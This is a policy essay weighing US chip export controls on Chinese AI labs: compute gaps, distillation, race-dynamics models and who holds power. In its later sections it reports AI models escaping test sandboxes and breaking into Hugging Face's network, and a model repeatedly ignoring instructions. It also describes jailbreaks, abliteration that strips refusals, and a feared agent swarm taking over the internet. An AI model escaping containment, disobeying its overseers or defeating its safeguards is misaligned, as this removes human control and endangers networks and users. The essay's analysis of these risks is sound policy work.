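In January 2025, DeepSeek set off an argument over how much a shortage of computing power holds Chinese models back. It released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model of that kind. The company reported spending less than $6 million on computing for the final training of the underlying model. American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value. Critics of the controls inferred that scarcity had made Chinese engineers efficient and that chips no longer decided who could build a strong model. Dario Amodei,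 Anthropic's chief executive, argued instead that DeepSeek's savings were much less dramatic than they looked, because one of Anthropic's own leading models had cost only tens of millions of dollars to train, and that efficient engineers would do still more with more chips.

Events since then have not fully supported either side. NIST reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models still lagged behind the best American ones, and in spring 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind. But other Chinese developers caught up with DeepSeek, and in July 2026 Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Moonshot had "all but erased" the American lead. Better measurements suggest that this was an overstatement, but nobody who expected the controls to open up a wide gap would have predicted such a headline.

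Algorithmic progress by itself helps both sides. It shortens the delay that a given compute gap causes, but the follower gets closer in ability only if it finds better methods than the leader's or learns the leader's own. Chinese engineers have found some better methods. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same underlying model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training on tasks, and the result has about a third as many parameters as Kimi K3. Qi notes that American labs have copied Chinese methods for running models cheaply.

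Published research is the easiest way to learn the leader's methods. An American lab may try many approaches before one works, and once it announces a result, even without details, others know which direction to pursue with their limited compute. Lambert adds that American data companies sell Chinese labs training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and receives a score. A Chinese lab may be able to buy many of the same environments as its American rivals and release the resulting model sooner.

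Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The most valuable outputs today are records of how a strong model works through a long task, such as finding a bug in a large program, trying a fix and correcting its own mistakes. A lab that collects enough of these records can skip much of the trial and error that produced the skill. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, to teams connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it reported a larger operation in September. The companies have not confirmed the details, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the accusation.

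### How much does Chinese progress depend on American models?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, argues that Chinese labs remain close behind American ones because of their talent, loopholes in the controls, and large-scale distillation. Scaling01 found some circumstantial support for this. Since about autumn 2025, the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips and less data. But catching up is generally easier than leading, and Scaling01 tracked only the fastest-improving Chinese labs.

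Lambert doubts that distillation is the main factor, because copying a model's answers does not give a lab the systems that run thousands of training environments at once or the skill to combine them. The record on hacking fits this view fairly well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits. American companies restrict such outputs, so a lab relying on distillation would have had little to copy. If so, GLM-5.3's success a month later is hard to attribute to copying. Z.ai credits more training environments and more compute spent on them.

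My reading of this would change if American labs cut off the supply and Chinese progress slowed.

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation in 2026, and BIS restricted the renting of chips that November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts Chinese models' possible lag at up to nine months. Because both changes came in the same year, it will be hard to tell which was responsible if the lag does grow.

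The benefit of access to American models also depends partly on chips. A lab needs computing power to train on data copied from those models, and it needs a great deal more for newer methods in which a model attempts the same task many times and learns from its scores. Current evidence suggests that access to American ideas helps determine how closely Chinese labs can follow American ones, and that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to take the lead.

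On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated recent progress, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. About 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months, assuming they run at 40% of their top speed. That many chips would equal around 1% of the compute available to Chinese developers.

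This counts against the simplest argument for the controls, that Chinese labs lack the computing power for the training run, and it is more persuasive because it comes from a company that campaigns for tighter controls. But finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of chips may therefore hurt Chinese labs mostly before the final training run begins. How much that matters depends on how quickly the results of American experiments reach China.

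### Does a compute lead compound?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. No lab has achieved "full" self-improvement, in which people have no part in the work. According to Rhodium Group, the central dispute over the controls is whether full self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects.

Anthropic argues that a lab with more compute can run more experiments and so finds better algorithms. Once AI does the research, more compute also gives the lab more researchers, and each improved model speeds up the search for the next. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Jensen Huang, co-founder of Nvidia, which would profit from looser controls, treats self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development.

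AI has begun to speed up AI research to a limited extent. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI helped with the research. People still choose the research directions and decide how to use the chips.

Under the lag formula, such a speed-up could compound. Suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress in American labs, so that they make two years' gains in one and efficiency grows 36-fold a year instead of sixfold. If none of the extra progress reaches China, Chinese labs fall behind by a further factor of six each year. With Chinese hardware growing fourfold a year, that adds about seven months to the forward-looking lag annually, and the lag would reach Anthropic's 12 to 24 months within one to three years. If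 half of the extra progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, reaches China, the lag grows by less than three months a year.

There are good reasons to expect less. Experiments take time no matter how clever the researcher is, and the easiest improvements may run out. Chinese labs can also use AI for research, and Kimi K3 was already among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Lambert also notes that if self-improvement needs data from users, labs that release their models sooner could benefit more.

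A lag measured in months shrinks whenever the leader speeds up, even if the follower is no closer in ability, so the shorter lags of 2026 do not by themselves rule out compounding. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months and 8 index points behind closed models in early 2026. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress, so the frontier was apparently moving faster than usual, and Chinese labs sped up enough to stay within reach of it. That favours the gradual view for the period up to the summer, during which American models were still widely available to copy and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad with few restrictions.

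## Is the world safer when fewer developers reach the frontier?

The controls probably set Chinese developers back a few months, and may keep some from the frontier altogether. Supporters say this improves safety because fewer developers means fewer chances of disaster, a delay gives defenders time, and a small group is easier to regulate. Critics answer that the improvement depends on how careful the remaining developers are, and that a small group could use its position to take power.

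### Why the number of developers matters

Suppose *n* developers can each build a dangerous model, and each has the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the annual risk is about 3% with three developers and nearly 10% with ten.

The risks from different developers are correlated because developers train models in similar ways. A flaw in the common method could affect all of them, in which case an extra developer adds less risk than the formula implies. A developer six months behind also adds less risk because it mostly builds things that someone else has already built without disaster.

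Developers also differ in how careful they are, and for some dangers only the least careful one matters. If ten companies each decide whether to publish a dangerous model, it becomes public even if only one chooses to publish, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

Each developer is also another place where spies or criminals can steal a model. But thieves gain most by stealing from the leading developer, and slowing Chinese laboratories does nothing to secure American ones. It may even give Chinese spies more reason to steal American models.

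One government can inspect three companies much more easily than two governments can inspect dozens, most of them Chinese. But a few very rich companies may resist regulation more effectively by lobbying. Industry protests helped end the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS enforced it.

### What the delay bought in 2026

Cybersecurity is the best test so far of whether a delay helps defenders. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for software flaws before attackers had anything similar.

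| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Selected organisations |
| June | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Registered organisations |
| 14 August | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners |
| Late August | GLM-5.3, as published weights | Anyone |

Defenders used the time to find and fix software flaws. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic reports that Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Both figures come from the company that built the model, and neither measures how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used. Axios pointed out in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models.

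The first model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos came from OpenAI, another American company, so export controls could not have prevented it. According to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key tests in June. Defenders kept their head start because both companies require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains.

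The head start ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai had held the weights back for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). One developer that publishes its weights can therefore matter more for misuse than several that don't. The next head start may be shorter. The UK's AISI found that open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 trailed the best closed models at hacking by 6 to 10 months, while GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 to 7.

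It is unclear how much those five months helped. In early autumn Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been available to download for more than a month, with little public sign of harm. He was less sure by 30 October, when he published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Companies had just disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, which people were calling "Black October", and emergency security teams were overstretched. Lambert still expects an expensive adjustment rather than a collapse.

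The lack of much harm in September is poor evidence about what would have happened in April, because defenders had been fixing flaws for five months by September. We would expect little harm whether the delay had worked or had been unnecessary. "Black October" is just as ambiguous, because defenders disclose flaws as they fix them. GLM-5.3 also has limits. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, though no other open model had done as well, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

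There is better evidence that a head start cannot fully protect software users. Mozilla publishes fixes for Firefox some time before users receive them, and attackers can use the fixes to locate the flaws. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that they and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and up to 48 hours to exploit the flaws. It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the team had spent over $100,000 on preparation and early tests. No provider's safeguards stopped the work. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing.

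A delay of some months helps defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but each new fix gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before users install the update. To prevent this, defenders have to get fixes to users faster from now on, however long the delay was. Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough.

An extra developer can also help defenders. Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, not only partners chosen by a few American companies.

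Only part of the five months came from the controls. If the leaky controls of 2022 to 2026 delayed Chinese models by six weeks to five months, then without the controls a model like GLM-5.3 might have become public between April and mid-July. If it had come out in April, defenders would have had almost no head start.

Delay may also help more against hacking than against most other threats. A company can write a software fix in days and send it to millions of users. Defending against a new pathogen would require vaccines, protective equipment and checks on who orders DNA, most of which take years to put in place, so a delay of a few months would help much less.

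### Are Chinese developers less careful?

Keeping Chinese laboratories from the frontier would do less for safety if they were as careful as American ones. The most often quoted figures are from 2025. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had then published any safety test results, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that, with a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

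The safety gap between Chinese and American models looks smaller in 2026 and varies more by type of request. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI set that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but still much more often than American ones. Its developer, Z.ai, had published no safety results for it.

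By August the company was more cautious. Besides delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights, it trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. These defences were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the protected versions of Claude. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot went further in October and cut hacking data before releasing a new model. Even so, Ament and colleagues thought Moonshot's early test results showed that the model might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

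Chinese developers also face rules at home. In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) describes a registration system for generative AI services offered to the Chinese public. A company must submit a security assessment of more than 100 pages and test its model against 31 listed risks. By the end of 2025, the regulator had registered 748 services. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines or suspension for companies that fail or skip registration.

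This system is a real constraint, and Beijing could use it against catastrophic risks. For now it mainly enforces the state's standards for content and security. It applies to services inside China, so it does little to restrict someone abroad who downloads a model and runs it privately.

These comparisons are open to good objections. CAISI tested American models with all the protections ordinary customers get, including separate filters that block dangerous requests, but it ran downloaded Chinese models on its own servers, without any protections their developers add to their own services. This is an unfair measure of how careful a company is, though a reasonable measure of what a criminal with the weights could do. The samples were small, with 30 malicious hacking requests, and the biology test measured how willingly and fully a model answered, not whether the answers were right. CAISI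 belongs to the American government and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so both have an interest in the result.

The models differ most clearly in how they reach users. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, or use *abliteration*, which finds and removes the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals. Filters on the developer's servers don't apply to copies that run elsewhere.

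Criminals and spies can misuse closed models too. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude to carry out most of a large espionage campaign. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and close their accounts, which a developer can't do when attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers.

Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to withhold the weights of their best models. If they do, much of this difference will disappear. But the controls may encourage them to release weights, because a company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can still win them by letting others run its models.

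### Accidents at the leading laboratories

Training models to refuse dangerous requests protects against misuse, but a developer can still have trouble keeping its own models under control, as American developers did in 2026. In July an OpenAI model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) counts this as a complete cyberattack without human direction. Anthropic also disclosed incidents over the summer, and independent researchers reported one with Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

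In tests so far, Chinese models have behaved no better than American ones. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. American developers are at least working on the problem. In November, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, tried to escape its sandbox less often in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

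Only a very capable model can break out of a test and into another company's network, as happened in these accidents. The leading developers have the most capable models, and export controls leave those developers in place. In the earlier example, ten developers with a 1% chance of catastrophe each ran a joint risk of nearly 10%. If only three developers remained but each had a 4% chance, the joint risk would be higher, at 11.5%. The effect of export controls on this risk therefore depends largely on whether a longer lead makes developers more careful or leaves them under just as much pressure to cut corners.

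### Who holds the power

*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay in favour of the controls, concedes that they are political in a way that other safety measures are not. People of any nationality can agree that the world would be safer if fewer actors had powerful AI, but they cannot agree on which actors. The essay answers the researcher Zilan Qian, who objects to calling the controls a safety measure and cites the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that where people sit determines what they think. An American researcher who worries about catastrophe may see the controls as neutral risk reduction, while a Chinese colleague with the same worry has reason to see them as a plan for American dominance.

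Having fewer developers at the frontier could be dangerous even if everyone in Washington meant well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers what would happen if one state built AI far more capable than people before its rivals did. That state might gain an advantage that no other could overcome, and its rule could replace the present system of independent states. The paper also reports reasons to doubt this outcome. Rivals might find countermeasures or steal the technology, and slow manufacturing and procurement would still limit how quickly the leading state could put its AI's ideas to use.

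AI could also let someone hold power permanently within a country. Anthropic describes the most worrying way this could happen in its case against Beijing. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch, censor and arrest others, and those people can refuse. AI that did their work would remove that limit. Anthropic concludes that democracies should stay ahead, and China's record of censorship and surveillance is a strong reason to fear a Chinese lead. But the same AI would also help an elected president who did not want to leave office, or the head of a company that controlled the best models.

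Effective controls would leave frontier models with a handful of American companies and the government that has authority over them. Rivals are one check on such a group, because they can expose a company's failures, as Fasano and colleagues did with Z.ai, and give customers and foreign governments somewhere else to take their business. Open-weight models are another check, because outsiders can study them without permission, as Epoch AI did when it showed what GLM-5.3 could do to Firefox. But researchers who want to test the strongest closed model have to ask the company that owns it.

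The controls may slow Chinese AI but also concentrate power within China by giving the government more control over the industry. Sun argues that companies cut off from foreign chips come to depend on state-subsidised computing power. One development zone in Beijing repays 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it doesn't. The more a company relies on such subsidies, the harder it is for the company to refuse officials' requests.

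### Which catastrophes become less likely

The case for having fewer developers is strongest when the concern is misuse by criminals, terrorists and small states. They cannot build frontier models themselves and depend on someone else to publish, sell or lose one. The leading Chinese laboratories have been the main publishers of weights for strong models, so holding them back delays, but does not prevent, anyone being able to download a model with a given capability. The benefit depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

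Export controls probably reduce the risk of losing control of AI slightly, though they could increase it. Fewer laboratories would run dangerous experiments, but the first system that people cannot control will most likely come from a leading developer, and the controls don't slow the leaders down. The controls help mainly if the leaders use the extra time for safety work.

Concentrating frontier AI development in the United States makes it more likely that Americans will irreversibly seize power, and less likely that China's government will do so over the rest of the world. Whether people consider this a good trade will depend on whether they trust American institutions. The effect on the risk of war depends less on the number of developers than on how China's government reacts to being shut out.

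A longer lead would give defenders more time to prepare, but it would also give the leader more time to turn its advantage into lasting dominance. If a rival were only six months behind, both would have little time. With a two-year lead, defenders would have much longer, but so would whoever controls the leading models, and if AI is by then doing most AI research, that may be enough time to make the lead permanent.

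## Do the controls calm the race or intensify it?

A longer American lead makes people safer only if someone uses it to be careful. Supporters of the controls expect a bigger lead to ease American fears of losing the race, while critics expect the controls to increase Chinese fears. A mathematical model from 2013 allows for both effects and gives a condition that determines which is stronger.

### Lead divided by enmity

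*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the simplest case, there are two teams that know each other's abilities. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

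A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a safe win by its rival would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's ability exceeds the follower's by *D*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *D*, which is worth almost *s* − *D*. It accepts defeat as long as

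*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is larger than *e*. Some illustrative numbers:

| Situation | Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lead doubles | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
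| Lead doubles, enmity rises by half | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Lead and enmity both double | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lead rises by half, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

In this model, controls reduce the risk if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Only the follower's enmity matters, because the follower decides whether to gamble. For chip controls, Beijing's enmity is how bad it thinks an American victory would be. That depends on what Americans say they would do with a victory as well as on what they refuse to sell.

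Chinese models trail by about six months, and the leaky controls of 2022 to 2026 probably account for between six weeks and five months of that. If they account for six weeks, they lengthened the lead by a third, and a one-third rise in enmity would cancel the benefit. If they account for three months, they doubled the lead. Nobody has measured enmity even this roughly. People who say that relations with Beijing were already terrible in 2022 are in effect claiming that *e* was already close to 1, in which case the controls could hardly have raised it and the longer lead was nearly all gain.

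Armstrong and colleagues also suggested ways to reduce enmity, including building trust, merging projects and "sharing technologies or discoveries". Export controls instead restrict the sharing of technology.

The model leaves out luck, so the team with even a slightly higher score always wins. It also has only one round and assumes that both teams feel the same enmity. The most important omission here is that the United States has several competing teams. *D* is the leader's distance from its nearest rival, which for a leading American laboratory is usually another American laboratory, whose chip supply the controls do not restrict.

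### Followers who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race in which a longer lead can do harm, which it never does in the 2013 model. The race lasts many rounds, and in each round a state can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A follower that is far behind or only moderately hostile waits, but one that is hostile and fairly capable deploys early because cutting corners is its only way to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

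Pushing China far behind might be safe, and so might letting it draw level. Half-enforced controls could be worse than either, because they hold a capable country a few months behind while making it angrier. Whether a six-month gap is small enough to be dangerous depends on how much time a laboratory could save by skipping precautions. China would have little reason to gamble if skipping them saved two weeks, but a strong reason if it saved a year.

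*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. In the paper's terms, a race is *decisive* if a small advantage in performance makes victory nearly certain. In a perfectly decisive race with known abilities, the leader's safety is exactly *D*/*e*, as before. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners helps less, and both sides are generally more careful. Belief in recursive self-improvement could therefore be dangerous in itself, because a government that thinks a three-month lead will compound into permanent dominance has more reason to cut corners than one that expects gradual change.

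They also studied how each side's knowledge of the other affects the race. The follower tends to give up when everyone can see that the gap is wide, but both sides cut corners when everyone can see that it is narrow, as in the space race after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. On balance, public knowledge of each side's abilities makes the race safer unless the race is highly decisive. An instructive case is the missile race of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and American officials privately believed they were far behind. In 1961, they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles. The United States had 40 by then and more than 1,000 by 1965.

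Export controls also affect how much the United States knows about China's AI progress. Smuggling to evade them is secret, and estimates of its scale vary so widely that an American official could imagine a Chinese project that doesn't exist. Published model weights reduce this uncertainty, because anyone can test what the best Chinese models do.

The basic model becomes more realistic if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each side's caution then protects it less, so both take fewer precautions. In the simplest version, with enmity at 0.9 and responsibility for safety split equally, precautions fall by up to 45%.

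Warnings about danger can also speed up a race. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), competitors learn from a credible public warning how far a laboratory has got, as well as what to defend against. Advanced laboratories therefore withhold some true findings, and reporting them confidentially would provoke rivals less. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 may have spurred rivals in a similar way. A Chinese security analyst wrote at the time that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

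Experimental evidence on how people behave when they are ahead or behind is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 338 people playing in pairs. Each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or Unsafe and move one and a half steps. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, and those ahead chose it less. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe nearly doubled after their opponent did.

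I would not put much weight on these patterns. The researchers looked for them only after their main predictions had failed, including the prediction that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hurt others too. The pattern supports both sides of the debate over the controls equally, since players took fewer risks when they were ahead and more when they were behind.

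### What supporters would do with a longer lead

Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper safety work, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It said a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its AI safe.

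This fits the 2013 model well. But in Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, American laboratories release models with sudden jumps in ability, the economy grows at an unprecedented rate, American AI spreads around the world, and nobody slows down. The paper explains why a lead would make caution feasible, but says much less about who would choose it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed that gap in the autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace", Amodei (2026) wrote, giving two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposed *pacing*, or limiting how fast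 capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explicitly combined this with chip controls, arguing that the United States should pursue safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejects a complete pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, but calls for speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. In terms of the 2013 model, he wants to keep *D* large while reducing *e*. That is the right combination if it is available. Whether Beijing will trust a government that is withholding its chips depends on negotiation, which the model does not cover.

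### How much slowing can a lead pay for?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if used well. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) estimated how long a leader could stop before a rival caught up. In this model, the follower starts six months behind and improves through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas, which at first account for 81% of its progress. Once the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to absorb, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

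The paper takes its inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. The difference between 4.4 and 12 months also overstates the effect of the controls, because the United States would have far more compute than China even without them. In Gan's equations, research speed grows with the square root of compute. With a sixfold compute gap, and the flow of ideas and the starting lag unchanged, the follower catches up in about seven months. With a twelvefold gap, roughly what strict enforcement might produce in 2027, it takes about eight. On these numbers, strict enforcement would let the leader pause for about six more weeks before the follower caught up, so restricting the flow of American ideas might do more than restricting chips further.

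A leader that slows down alone can also raise global risk. In Gan's model, some domestic safety rules do this even though they make the leader itself less likely to cause a catastrophe, because a follower that keeps racing catches up just when AI is most capable. A longer lead makes that less likely.

American laboratories also compete with each other. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), uses the same model of AI progress but leaves out China. Its three competing laboratories still race, taking 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

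The 75% figure is an assumption at the high end of the range the paper considers, so the difference between the results matters more than their absolute values. Most of the hurry comes from competition for commercial leadership. If one laboratory holds back, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Together, the two papers suggest that neither side's usual argument is enough. A bigger lead over China would not slow American laboratories down, because they are mostly racing one another. A law binding all of them could, but the slower pace they would jointly prefer takes 51 months longer, which exceeds any plausible lead over China if China keeps racing. The controls could allow a delay of months, but a delay of years would require China to slow down too.

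### Have American laboratories slowed down?

So far, American labs have used their lead to release models more carefully, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but have hardly used it to develop them more slowly. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled.

In September six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan expects it not to slow the race, though the audits could reduce risk in other ways. In November Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, and that the company had taken first steps towards voluntarily following its proposed limits. It is too early to see whether these commitments affect how fast models improve. Amodei also concedes that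 a leading company "accelerates the field", even if it hopes to pull others towards better practices.

The federal government has not used the lead for caution either. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration cites the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI, and that it has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would do what people intend. They object to Aschenbrenner partly because a lead gives a country room for safety only if its government wants to use it that way.

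Supporters can answer that the lead has been too short. If politicians invoke China when it is six months behind, they would presumably do so more if it caught up. But Epoch AI's figures since 2023 include a lag of as much as 14 months, which is inside Anthropic's target range, and no leading American laboratory paused development in those years. Amodei argues in the September essay that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. I find that reasonable about 2023, but it means there is no example yet of laboratories using a lead to be cautious on the scale supporters have in mind.

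### The case against racing

People who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing sacrifices safety, that its advocates overrate the prize, and that racing makes a country's opponent more likely to race.

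If they are right, the best choice depends on what the rival is doing. Holding back may be foolish if the rival is determined to race, but if it would also prefer to go slowly, racing pushes it to race too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a country that drops safety rules to stay ahead is left with the added risk after its advantage has worn off.

This does not count directly against export controls, which slow the rival without requiring anyone at home to speed up. One can consistently support controls and oppose racing, as Amodei does. But Beijing sees all of American policy, and controls that arrive together with promises of AI "dominance" look like part of a race, whatever their designers intended. Even Rendall and colleagues, who want to avoid a race, take the loosening of controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing, which implies that they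 see tight controls as a sign of racing.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is, at least publicly, trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't yet see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

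In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for action to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare such calls to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), call the "AI race" a misnomer and criticise Amodei for stressing safety at home while promoting an arms-race story abroad. Anthropic itself warns in its paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

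An interested party can still be right, so we should look at what China does. Beijing's main AI policy, AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy and the state. Leading Chinese laboratories have published their best models, which would be unusual if they were racing in secret. Chinese companies also spend far less on AI than American ones.

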